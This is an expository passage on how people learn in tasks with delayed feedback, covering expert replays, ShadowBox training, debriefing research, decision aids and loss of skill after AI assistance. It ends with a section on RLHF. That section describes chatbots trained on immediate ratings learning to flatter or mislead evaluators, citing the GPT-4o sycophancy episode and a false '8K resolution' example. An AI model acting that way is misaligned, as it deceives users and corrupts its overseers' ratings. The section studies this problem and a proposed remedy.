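The third-day scores in the water task are also averages over six runs, so they combine what people had retained with what they learned that day. Someone who had forgotten a lot but relearned it quickly could still get a good average. The students in Brunstein and Gonzalez's study could also learn during the test, because they found out after each bag whether they had been right. Gonzalez and Madhavan gave no feedback on the second day, so the scores from that day are a better measure of what people had retained.

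## Expert replays and debriefing after a run

If people learn by remembering cases, beginners are at a disadvantage because most of the decisions they remember are their own poor ones. After a run, they can look for better examples by watching how a skilled player handled the same task, comparing their reasoning with an expert's, or going through the run with someone who understands the system. Reviewing at this point doesn't take time away from making decisions.

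### Replays of one's own run and an expert's

In an experiment published in 2005, Gonzalez trained four groups on a dynamic task that ran in real time. Each group got different help on the first day. On the second day, everyone repeated the task without the help.

| Group | Help on the first day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Outcome feedback only | Improved with practice |
| Detailed outcomes | Outcome feedback broken down into steps | Learned less than the control group at first, and did no better on the second day |
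| Own replay | A run, then a replay of it | Did better than the detailed-outcomes group in training, but no better than the control group on the second day |
| Expert replay | A run, then a replay of a highly skilled participant's run | Pulled ahead midway through training and stayed ahead on the second day |

Gonzalez explains the results with instance-based learning theory. Reading the detailed outcomes during the task left people less time to consider other options, so they stored fewer cases in memory. Both kinds of replay gave people extra cases without requiring them to play. But watching their own run reinforced decisions that weren't very good, while watching the expert's run gave them better decisions to remember.

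The shop example suggests another reason why the two replays might differ. A manager who watches their own run sees only the same orders and surplus again. A skilled manager's run begins with the same fall in stock but has no surplus later, so watching it shows the manager what different orders would have done in the same situation.

The own-replay group also watched a replay, so a rest from playing or a second look at the task can't explain the advantage of the expert replay. But conditions were the same on both days, so people who had memorised the expert's moves could have done well on the second day without knowing why the moves worked. People might also have picked up a general rule from the replay, or tried harder after seeing how well someone could do. A transfer test would help to separate these explanations. Gonzalez's account also ranks the groups without giving the size of the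 differences, so it doesn't show how much an expert replay helps.

Gonzalez and colleagues treat the expert replay as a form of feedforward and cite this experiment as evidence that feedforward improves both learning and retention. Their own experiment with an army officer's written advice was less successful, and they suggested that novices might do better with demonstrations. An expert replay provides such a demonstration, since the shop manager can watch a skilled manager see a stock of 80 and order only 15. But the two experiments used different tasks, so we can't conclude from them that demonstrations work better than written advice.

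### Comparing judgments with a panel of experts

A replay shows what an expert did, but viewers have to work out the reasons for themselves. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe a method that supplies the reasons as well. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed it to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. It works as follows:

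1. Trainees read a realistic scenario, which stops at several decision points.
2. At each one, they rank a few options, usually between three and six. The options may be actions, but they may also be goals to put first, cues to watch or information to look for.
3. They write down the reasons for their ranking in a small box, which gave the method its name.
4. They see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. If the experts disagreed, trainees also see the minority view.
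5. They compare the two sets of reasons and write down what the experts noticed that they had missed.

Suppose it is week 5 in the shop, with 85 units in stock, sales of 15 a week and 90 units on order. The options are to order 0, 15 or 30 units. A trainee who looks at the half-empty shelf might choose 30. An expert would choose 0, because 90 units will arrive over the next three weeks and the shop will sell only 45. The trainee learns within minutes that they overlooked the goods on order. From the stock figures alone, they would not see a surplus until week 7, and even then they would not see its cause.

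The method has a precedent in Bloom and Broder (1950), who asked students to think aloud while answering difficult multiple-choice questions. When they didn't know an answer, weaker students tended to guess or move on, while successful ones ruled out options that seemed wrong. Bloom and Broder then gave the weaker students records of what the successful ones had said and let them find the differences for themselves. According to Klein and Borders, the weaker students' scores improved.

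Hintze tested ShadowBox on 29 fire officers in New York State who had become lieutenants within the past year. All 29 worked through four scenarios in a day, but only 14 saw the experts' answers. On the last scenario, these 14 officers' rankings matched the experts' more closely, scoring 86.9 compared with 73.6 for the others (p < 0.001). Hintze didn't account for the officers' starting scores, so some of this gap may have existed before the training. Hintze also led the discussions in person, so it was unclear whether the method would work without a skilled instructor.

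Klein and Borders therefore removed the discussion. They used scenarios about soldiers dealing with civilians, because troops who were effective in combat often antagonised people who might have cooperated. In one scenario, marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children. About 60 marines spent three hours on four such scenarios, and roughly half of them saw the experts' answers after each decision.

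Among the marines who saw these answers, the share of first choices that matched the experts' rose from 46% in the first scenario to 59% in the last (p = 0.01). The other group matched the experts only 44% of the time in the last scenario (p = 0.02 for the difference between the groups). Klein and Borders describe the rise as a 28% improvement, which amounts to roughly one more matching choice for every two marines, since each scenario had only three or four decisions. In the group without the experts' answers, 14 marines improved and 17 got worse, so practice and writing down reasons did not seem to be enough on their own.

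The two groups were not entirely comparable, because all the marines who saw the experts' answers were at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, while about half of the others were at Camp Pendleton in California. But the groups did not differ significantly in the first scenario, and Klein and Borders found no significant difference between the two sites.

In a second trial, 30 newly commissioned army officers did the same scenarios on tablets in an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the experts rose from 48% to 58% (p = 0.04). This trial had no comparison group, and everyone did the scenarios in the same order, so an easier final scenario could have produced the rise. The marines' results make this less likely, because the scenarios that came first and last had been about equally difficult for them.

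### Who counts as an expert

Agreeing with experts is useful only if the experts are right. In Gonzalez's experiment, the expert was someone who had performed very well on the task. Klein and Borders recruited eight experienced military personnel for their panel, then removed five because their answers did not fit the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to gain civilians' trust. This makes sense if an organisation has already chosen an approach and wants people to adopt it. But the scores then show only that the marines' answers moved towards that approach, and the trial provides no evidence on whether it leads to better results with civilians. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how agreement with the panel translates into performance on the job.

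This problem is worse when outcomes are late. People who rarely see the results of their decisions may learn little from them, even over a long career. Economists and company presidents were among those who did badly in Sterman's investment game. A panel chosen for seniority could teach learners to ignore goods on order. An organisation could reduce this risk by testing candidates on old cases with known results and choosing those who judge them well.

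ShadowBox is also simpler than a dynamic decision task. The scenario continues the same way whatever trainees choose, so they never deal with the consequences of their own earlier mistakes. They also choose from a list, whereas in real work they would have to think of the options themselves. The training might therefore teach people to recognise a good decision without making them better at managing a series of linked ones. Klein and Borders suggest that future versions could let trainees' choices change what happens next.

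### What happens in a debriefing

In a debriefing, people review a run they have just finished, usually with someone leading the discussion. Armies have done this for decades under the name "after-action review", and the practice has spread to medicine, aviation and other fields. Participants typically start with what happened and what they were trying to do, then discuss why the results differed from the plan, and finally decide what to do differently next time.

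A meta-analysis of debriefing defined it by four requirements. Participants must work out some of the lessons themselves. The purpose must be to improve, not to judge anyone, because people who expect to be punished tend to hide information. The discussion must be about specific events, not someone's general strengths and weaknesses. The information must come from more than one source, such as several team members, an observer or a recording. This definition excludes a coach simply telling someone how to improve and a person keeping a diary alone.

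*Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks* (Qudrat-Ullah, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of debriefing. In an *outcome-oriented debriefing*, participants see an expert's solution and compare it with their own. In a *process-oriented debriefing*, the leader explains how the system's structure, including its delays and feedback loops, produced the results participants saw.

These names can be misleading. Outcome-oriented debriefing gives people much more than outcome feedback. It includes a good solution, which makes it more like Gonzalez's expert replay. The "process" in process-oriented debriefing refers mainly to how the system turns decisions into results, and less to how participants made those decisions.

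| | What the shop manager might discuss after week 10 |
|---|---|
| Outcome-oriented | "An expert ordered 35 units in week 1 and 15 a week after that. How did your orders differ, and when?" |
| Process-oriented | "Your stock rose from 110 in week 7 to 150 in week 10, although you had almost stopped ordering. Which orders arrived in those weeks, and why did you place them?" |

In the second discussion, the manager would trace the surplus to the orders that caused it, which is hard while new results keep arriving. Like other causal explanations, this one should also help if delivery times change.

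Outcome-oriented discussion is quicker and gives the manager something to copy. Qudrat-Ullah suggests that it may be enough for familiar, well-structured tasks, and that process-oriented discussion should be more useful when a task involves uncertainty.

### Debriefing the managers of a fishing fleet

Qudrat-Ullah tested both kinds on up to 99 people in executive MBA programmes at three Canadian universities. Each participant managed a simulated fishing fleet to earn as much profit as possible, deciding every year how many ships to order and how much of the fleet to use. The task has two stocks, ships and fish. When catches are good, profits rise and managers are tempted to buy more ships. The larger fleet catches fish faster than they can reproduce, so each ship catches less, and the company may be left with ships it no longer needs.

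After a practice run, all participants did two more runs. Between those two, one group had an outcome-oriented debriefing and another had a process-oriented one, both as scripted discussions. The control group had a short break and was not allowed to discuss the task. Qudrat-Ullah measured performance by comparing each person's results with those of a fixed decision rule. A questionnaire tested knowledge with 14 questions about how pairs of variables were related and two open questions about the participant's strategy. The measure of mental effort was the time participants spent on decisions.

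Both groups that had a debriefing performed significantly better than the control group, and the process-oriented group did best. It also scored highest on both kinds of knowledge, while the control group's knowledge did not improve significantly. Explaining a system's structure appears to have helped more here than in the experiments in which people studied diagrams before they played. One plausible reason is that people who have just watched their own catches collapse don't have to imagine the problem being explained. Having a person lead the debriefing may also have helped, since the students in Kopainsky and Alessi's experiment, for example, had only a diagram on a screen. No experiment has compared the same explanation from the same teacher before and after a run.

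The results for effort are contradictory, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of debriefing makes decisions quicker. Qudrat-Ullah expected the process-oriented group to need more time because they would be thinking about how the system worked. According to the paper's results, they took less time than the outcome-oriented group, but its opening summary reports no difference. A separate conference abstract for *Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks* attributes more efficient decisions to the outcome-oriented debriefing.

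The experiment has other limitations. The paper reports significance levels but not how much profit each group made. The performance score averages over the runs, apparently including the one before the debriefing, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. On the other hand, the process-oriented debriefing covered the same relationships as the knowledge test, so people may have scored well partly because they remembered the discussion. The control group also spent less time thinking about the task, though this matters less for the comparison between the two kinds of debriefing if both took about the same time.

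Even the best group did not do significantly better than the fixed rule, so a company that only wanted good results from this fishery could have used the rule and skipped the training. Qudrat-Ullah comments that it would be naive to expect people to become experts after a couple of runs.

### How much debriefing helps overall

A 2013 meta-analysis by the researchers who proposed the four requirements pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants. On average, people and teams that had a debriefing performed 0.67 standard deviations better than the comparison, which the researchers describe as a 25% improvement. Without three studies that had extremely large effects, the average was 0.54, or 21%. One of the three was an earlier debriefing experiment by Qudrat-Ullah, with an effect of 2.83 standard deviations.

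These percentages match the change in a typical performer's rank. They don't mean that people sold 25% more or made 25% fewer mistakes. If performance follows a bell curve, a debriefing moves a team in the middle up by 0.67 standard deviations, which puts it ahead of about 75% of teams that had none, a rise of 25 percentage points. If teams differ little to begin with, a large rise in rank may make little practical difference.

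The meta-analysis also compared different kinds of debriefing. The figures below are effects in standard deviations:

| | All samples | Without the three extreme studies |
|---|---|---|
| All debriefings | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team debriefing, judged by the team's performance | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debriefing, judged by individuals' performance | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With someone leading the discussion | 0.75 | 0.53 |
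| Without a leader | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highly structured | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Moderately structured | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| With video or similar aids | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such aids | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The first column suggests that a debriefing works much better when its focus matches what is measured, for example when a team discusses its teamwork and researchers then measure the whole team's performance. Without the extreme studies, most of this advantage disappears, and so does almost all the benefit of a highly structured discussion over a moderately structured one. The advantage of having a leader remains, but only two samples had no leader. Video made no clear difference, which fits Gonzalez's finding that people gained little from rewatching their own run.

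The overall benefit is more certain than any of these comparisons. It was similar for teams and individuals, and for medical and other samples. In 29 of the samples, researchers compared the same people before and after a debriefing, so practice could have caused some of the improvement. But the 17 samples with a separate comparison group showed an effect at least as large (0.72, compared with 0.63), although many of the studies did not assign people at random. The effect was much larger in subjective ratings of performance (1.07) than on objective measures (0.58), perhaps because some raters expected an improvement. The objective figure is probably the better guide to what an organisation could expect.

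A systematic review of 70 healthcare studies found little firm evidence on which method of debriefing works best. This is compatible with the meta-analysis. Most studies are large enough to show that debriefing is better than nothing, but comparing two useful methods takes larger experiments because the difference between them is likely to be small. Qudrat-Ullah's experiment is unusual because it directly compares two methods on a task with delays.

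People may get some of the benefit without a leader or an expert. In a firefighting simulation, psychologists had participants stop and answer three questions: what they understood about the game, what they didn't understand, and what they would do differently. These participants then did better than people who weren't asked the questions, including some who spent the break on an unrelated task. They had to look for gaps in their knowledge and make a plan, which people who only watch a replay don't have to do. But fires respond to a decision within seconds or minutes, so participants could check their new ideas almost at once. Without such quick feedback, the shop manager might answer the same questions confidently but wrongly.

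### Reviewing a run before all the results are in

Nearly all of this research has studied debriefings held after the run was over. The task was simulated in 40 of the 46 samples in the meta-analysis, so researchers could wait for it to end before starting the discussion. When real work has long delays, an organisation has to debrief either soon, when people remember their reasons but don't know the results, or later, when they know the results but don't remember their reasons.

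A debriefing that comes too early can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the shop's staff meet at the end of week 5, when the stock is 85, another 120 units are on order, and customers are buying more than they used to. The shop will sell 60 units over the next four weeks, so the stock will rise to 145 in week 9. If the staff discuss only the results so far, they will probably conclude that they should have ordered more. A process-oriented discussion could reveal the coming rise before the final results are in, if someone asked what was already on order. The discussion would need a leader who understood the delay.

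A partial solution is to write down the reasons for a decision when making it, as ShadowBox trainees do, and to discuss them when the results arrive. This would keep people from forgetting what they knew when they decided and from adjusting their memories to fit the outcome. The meta-analysis could not determine how much the timing of the discussion matters, and its authors left that question for future research.

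There is just as little evidence on retention. Qudrat-Ullah tested people in the run that followed the debriefing. Klein and Borders compared the first and last scenarios of a single session. Of the experiments with replays, expert panels and fishing fleets, only Gonzalez's tested people on a later day, and that was the next day. The meta-analysis did not examine whether gains faded. Participants in its studies had an average of about three debriefings, so some of the gains may have depended on continuing help. This lack of evidence may not be a serious problem for a team that can debrief after every project, since the average session took only 18 minutes. It matters more for people who attend one training course and then make decisions alone for years.

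## Decision aids and what remains when they are removed

A *decision aid* is a display, program or adviser that helps people during a task. People who take one training course and then make decisions alone for years would have less to remember if they had an aid for every decision. But a company that introduces one may see its results improve while its staff learn nothing, or even lose skill.

### What an aid can take over

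An aid can track the current situation, forecast the delayed effects of decisions, or recommend an action. In week 5, the shop manager who ignores goods on order has 85 units in stock and sells 15 a week. Before the manager orders, an aid could show one of the following:

| Job | What the screen shows | What the manager still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | "85 in stock, 90 on order" | Work out what this means for the next order |
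| Forecasting | "If you order nothing now, stock will reach 130 in week 8" | Compare possible orders and choose one |
| Recommending | "Order 0" | Accept the advice or overrule it |

A recommendation leaves the manager the least to work out, so it gives the least practice. It also relies on the most assumptions. The count of goods on order is correct whatever customers do, but the forecast is correct only if they keep buying 15 units a week. The recommendation also depends on the stock target and the delivery time.

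Even a crude recommendation can help, because a machine applies it consistently. *Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Decision-Making and ILEs* (Qudrat-Ullah, 2015) describes a business game in which Hogarth and Makridakis had people compete against arbitrary decision rules. Consistent rules beat 41% of their human opponents on average, while rules with a random component beat 19%. But people can learn little from a recommendation. In Langley's oil market, the students who could consult a decision rule did best at first, then did less well after it was removed.

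A better display may do more for understanding. Qudrat-Ullah also describes a redesigned screen for the investment game that Sterman's players had played poorly. The new screen made the feedback loops easier to see, and people who used it performed better and learned more about the system.

### Support that competes for attention

In a real-time task, people have to read the aid while the situation keeps changing. In *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*, Lerch and Harter (2001) divided the work in such tasks into monitoring (tracking the key variables) and control (thinking of possible actions, evaluating them and choosing one). Both draw on the same limited attention.

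An aid could therefore free up attention so that people can monitor better, or it could support control with feedback, feedforward or both. Lerch and Harter examined these ideas in two studies and found that some kinds of support made performance worse. They concluded that helping people in real-time tasks may be very difficult, and that designers first need to understand in detail how people think during the task.

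Their division of the work suggests how help could backfire. Reading advice about control takes attention, possibly away from monitoring. Gonzalez gave a similar explanation for why detailed outcome feedback slowed learning. The shop manager has a week to read any advice, so the same kind of aid might do no harm there.

Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, tested two aids that had improved people's awareness of the situation in earlier experiments. Sixty-two students defended a simulated Canadian frigate in sixteen four-minute scenarios. They used five features of each aircraft to classify it as hostile, uncertain or harmless, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fired missiles at them. In half the scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds and students answered questions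 about the mission while the aircraft kept moving.

One group had a timeline on which each aircraft appeared as a bar moving towards the moment when it would hit the ship. A second group had a table that logged every change in the aircraft. The third group had no aid and did best. After an interruption, students took 2.1 seconds to act again without an aid, 2.6 seconds with the table and 3.0 seconds with the timeline. Students with the timeline also let hostile aircraft get significantly closer before destroying them. The table seemed to have a similar effect, but the difference was not quite significant. The results did not suggest that the aids weakened the defence only in interrupted scenarios.

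Students barely looked at the aids, which took up 7% (timeline) and 5% (table) of their viewing time in the 40 seconds after an interruption. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that even deciding whether to consult an aid takes effort, and that overloaded people narrow their attention. Students without an aid moved their gaze between parts of the screen more often, while those with an aid mostly looked at the centre of the radar. But eye movements don't show what people are thinking, and the extra panel changed the layout of the screen, which may have affected where students looked.

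More practice might have helped, since the students were new to the task and an earlier study had found that people used the timeline better once they had more experience. But the groups with aids showed no sign of catching up during this session. Asking users about mental load wouldn't have revealed the problem. Only students with the table reported significantly more load than those without an aid, although the evidence of a weaker defence was clearer for the timeline.

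### Help from a live facilitator

A human facilitator can notice when a learner is overloaded and wait to offer help. In *Yes we can*, Qudrat-Ullah (2014) tested help from a facilitator who gave information, strategies and rules of thumb. One group got this help only before the task, a second before and during it, and a third before, during and afterwards. Qudrat-Ullah measured performance, knowledge of the system's structure, knowledge of useful rules of thumb, and transfer to another task.

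The group with help at all three stages performed best, followed by the group with help before and during the task. The group with help only beforehand did poorly, which Qudrat-Ullah had not expected. That result fits the experiments in which people received a good rule or explanation and then failed to use it. However, help at each later stage was added to the help already given, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. A group with help only during the task would have been especially useful, since most decision aids offer that kind of help.

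Qudrat-Ullah's 2015 chapter gives a reason why a human facilitator might be hard to replace. Learners don't know at first which of their many experiences in a simulation matter outside it, and a facilitator can tell them. The chapter also describes a study of a tutor working with 30 children aged three to five. With the older children, the tutor's job was more often to check or confirm what they had done. A good tutor withdraws help as the learner improves, unlike an aid that always supplies the answer.

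### Students after the chatbot is gone

Chatbots can supply answers to almost any exercise, and researchers have begun to measure what students can do afterwards. The best-known experiment is by Bastani and colleagues, who published *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* in 2025. Nearly a thousand high-school students in three grades practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. All of them then took a test on their own. The table gives the results relative to students without AI, as reported in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*:

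| Practice with | Practice problems solved correctly | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues think that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". According to Knowledge at Wharton, they relied on it to solve the problems and didn't learn the concepts well enough for the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success. The hints prevented the harm, but students who had them learned no more than students who worked alone, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems.

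*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) found harm after much briefer use. In the experiment, 354 people worked on a series of fraction problems, and 191 of them had an AI assistant that would give the solution if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and had everyone work on the same three problems. People who had used the assistant did worse and were less persistent than those who had worked without it.

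Three problems make a small test. People who unexpectedly lose a tool may also be annoyed or discouraged, so some of the harm may reflect lower effort rather than less knowledge. Lower effort would still matter to a teacher or employer, but motivation might return quickly, while missing knowledge would require more teaching.

Some evidence comes from more realistic settings. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which some programmers, chosen at random, had access to AI while working with an unfamiliar code library. Those programmers later showed less mastery of the library. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared mathematics problems that were easier or harder to hand over to AI, as well as supervised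 and unsupervised work, and concluded that AI had reduced both study time and learning. Nobody assigned students to use AI, so other changes could have contributed, but the students were using the platform for their actual studies.

Using a decision aid does not always harm later unaided performance. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, people worked out the root cause of a problem with or without an AI assistant, then answered questions about the task without AI. Less educated participants who had used AI did modestly better on these questions, and the study found no evidence of harm in either education group. Because the questions were about the same problem and came immediately afterwards, they don't show whether anyone could solve a new problem unaided, which is why the paper does not use the word "learning". *Epistemic Transfer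 in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues, which found that assistance helped immediately but led to neither learning nor a loss of skill afterwards.

Comparisons between people who choose to use AI and people who don't are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, so this gap alone doesn't show that the help made them worse at the puzzles. However, performance with AI in the second phase systematically overestimated what people could do next.

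### Help designed to teach

AI can also write teaching material without being available to answer every question. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help, in one of four areas of mathematics. Only ChatGPT's help produced significantly larger learning gains than no help, but the gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help did not differ significantly.

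Another design helps students with how they study. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* concludes that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it is designed not to give answers and to focus on strategy and reflection. However, better study habits do not establish that students have improved at mathematics, and a longer follow-up would be needed to find out whether the habits last.

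Withholding answers seems to protect learning, but Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving chatbot shows that it doesn't guarantee a gain. Callaway and colleagues' planning tutor changed people's own strategies, which produced a gain that lasted at least a day. Students can instead use hints just to finish an exercise, by asking for more until little is left to work out.

These experiments also gave people a correct answer to learn from within minutes or hours, but a shop manager who orders too much stock on a bad recommendation won't see the surplus until weeks later.

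### Endoscopists after AI detection

Experienced professionals might be less likely to lose skill than students who are still acquiring it. The evidence comes mainly from endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI detection software highlights possible polyps during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The decline remained after adjustment for other differences.

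However, the study had no comparison group that never used AI, and it covered only three months before and three months after AI was introduced. According to the review, changes in the patients, the season or general trends could have contributed. The patients whom doctors examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from those they examined before. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

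A later Norwegian trial actually took the software away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI detection. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

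| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start, after allowing for differences between the doctors (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.34). Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last. The unadjusted final rate of 36.3% overstates any lasting gain because it comes mainly from four of the seven doctors, who had already found polyps more often before they used AI. The other three did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly in any phase.

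This is better evidence on withdrawal than the Polish study, but it can't rule out a loss of skill. The interval for the less experienced doctors is wide, and the estimate doesn't adjust for differences in their patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make it more likely that a doctor will find a polyp, so they could have hidden a decline. These doctors were also still gaining experience. If they normally improve with practice, a constant detection rate could mean that AI had cancelled out the improvement, although the trial found no significant effect of time in practice.

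For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the Polish figure of 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of growths and only the Polish figure takes account of other differences. The Norwegian doctors may have kept their skill because the software had never helped them much, which would have given them little reason to rely on it. A commentary on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, is even more optimistic. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, as it is titled, describes its view of how using AI detection affected endoscopists.

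### Dividing decisions between people and AI

If people will always work with an AI, their unaided skill matters mainly for what they add to the AI. Researchers call it *complementarity* when a person and an AI decide better together than either would alone. Gonzalez and Heidari (2025) take a cognitive approach to complementarity in dynamic decisions, and Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) propose a complementarity framework for decisions by teams of people and AI. Both papers appear in *Selected Publications*, a list from DDMLab, Gonzalez's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

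A simple calculation shows what complementarity requires of the person. Suppose a manager and an AI each make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay for a rush delivery. The AI is right 90 times and the manager 70 times, including six of the ten cases the AI gets wrong. They disagree in 32 cases. The manager is right in six of these and the AI in the other 26.

| How they settle disagreements | Right decisions out of 100 |
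|---|---|
| Always follow the manager | 70 |
| Always follow the AI | 90 |
| Always follow whoever is right | 96 |

The manager can reach 96 correct decisions out of 100 only by knowing when to overrule the AI. Each override either corrects an error or introduces one, so the team beats the AI only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the manager loses skill and would catch only two of the AI's ten errors, the best possible result falls to 92. An organisation that lets skills decay could therefore lose most of the benefit of having a person involved, even if the AI is never taken away.

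Late outcomes make it harder for managers to learn when to intervene, because they rarely find out which interventions were right. Dividing the work by what the manager and the AI can each observe could make the manager's task easier. The AI could count goods on order and forecast the stock, which people do badly, while the manager watches for information missing from the data, such as news that a supplier is about to close.

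Researchers disagree about what kind of AI people need. According to the title of one critical response, complementarity "needs augmentation, not emulation"; Gonzalez replied in 2026. The disagreement affects how people and AI should divide the work. An AI that ordered stock exactly as people do would also ignore goods already on order, so its advice would not help. But an AI that can predict a person's decisions could warn the manager just before a likely mistake and otherwise stay silent, which might avoid the distraction that Hodgetts and colleagues found.

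### When people can depend on an aid

A shop manager who can't work without a display of goods on order, like an accountant who can't work without a spreadsheet, has no problem as long as the aid is always available and someone can check it.

Whether people will have the aid depends partly on practical matters, such as power cuts, cancelled subscriptions and staff moving to other firms, and partly on which cases the aid covers. The Polish endoscopists still did hundreds of examinations without AI after their centres had introduced it, so any loss of unaided skill would have affected those patients directly. People who train for emergencies need to be especially careful about depending on an aid, since the emergency itself may disable it. For students, dependence defeats the purpose of an exercise if the exercise exists only to build a skill they will need later.

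A manager can easily check an aid's count of goods on order against the order book, but a recommendation whose effects arrive late is much harder to check. Suppose deliveries slow from four weeks to eight and nobody updates the aid. Its advice will look normal at first, and by the time the stock runs low, the manager will have followed it for weeks. To catch the error earlier, someone has to understand how the aid calculates its recommendation, which requires some of the knowledge the aid was supposed to make unnecessary. The same applies to people who use AI to help them rate the work of AI agents.

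An organisation can test an aid on past decisions whose results are known, and test its staff by having them occasionally work without the aid. But unaided work on real cases can lead to worse results. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about eight more of every 100 patients with the software than before they had it. Where withholding an aid could harm someone, recorded or simulated cases are a safer way to test what people can still do without it.

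## Showing evaluators simulated consequences before they rate

The remedies described so far help people who make decisions. Evaluators, who rate or approve an AI system's work, have a similar problem because they often have to judge the work before it has had any effect. One proposed solution is to simulate the effects and show them to evaluators first.

Developers use ratings to train AI models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model writes several answers to the same request and people choose the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the first model to give highly rated answers more often.

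### Why an immediate rating is a forecast

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three to buy. If the customer rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, the rating depends on how good they expect the television to be, and that expectation comes mostly from the chatbot. Better advice and exaggeration both raise the rating, so training rewards both. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

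The evaluator is in a worse position than the shop manager with the four-week delay, because the manager's stock figures are misleading only by accident, whereas training pushes the AI towards answers that mislead evaluators into giving high ratings.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' immediate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, so the company released it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings were only one of several changes, though, so it is unclear how much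 of the flattery they caused.

### How hindsight simulation works

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed a different order of events:

1. The user talks to the chatbot, which can see the features of all three televisions. The user can't.
2. The user buys one of them or nothing.
3. A *world model*, which is an AI model that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome. For example, the user finds out that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
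4. The evaluator, who has seen both the conversation and the outcome, gives a rating.
5. Developers train the chatbot on these ratings.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out step 3. To define what this step changes, Liang and colleagues start with the user's utility after the conversation:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

The conversation ends at time k, and N is the number of later steps that count. The reward r depends on the state of the world s, the user's action a and the user's preferences. As in shaped rewards, γ gives later rewards less weight. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the conversation has left the user in state of mind z. The two kinds of rating then approximate different averages:

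- *Foresight value* = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)
- *Hindsight value* = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is what the person believes about the world after the conversation, and P is what the world model predicts from its own information, w. The conversation can change b, but it can't change P if the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. In both cases, the conversation affects what the user buys, as it should.

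Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The chatbot falsely claims that Option A has 8K resolution, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. The world model assigns this a probability of 10%.

| The chatbot's answer | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Option A has 8K resolution" | Option A | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
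| "None of them has 8K resolution" | None | 0 | 0 |

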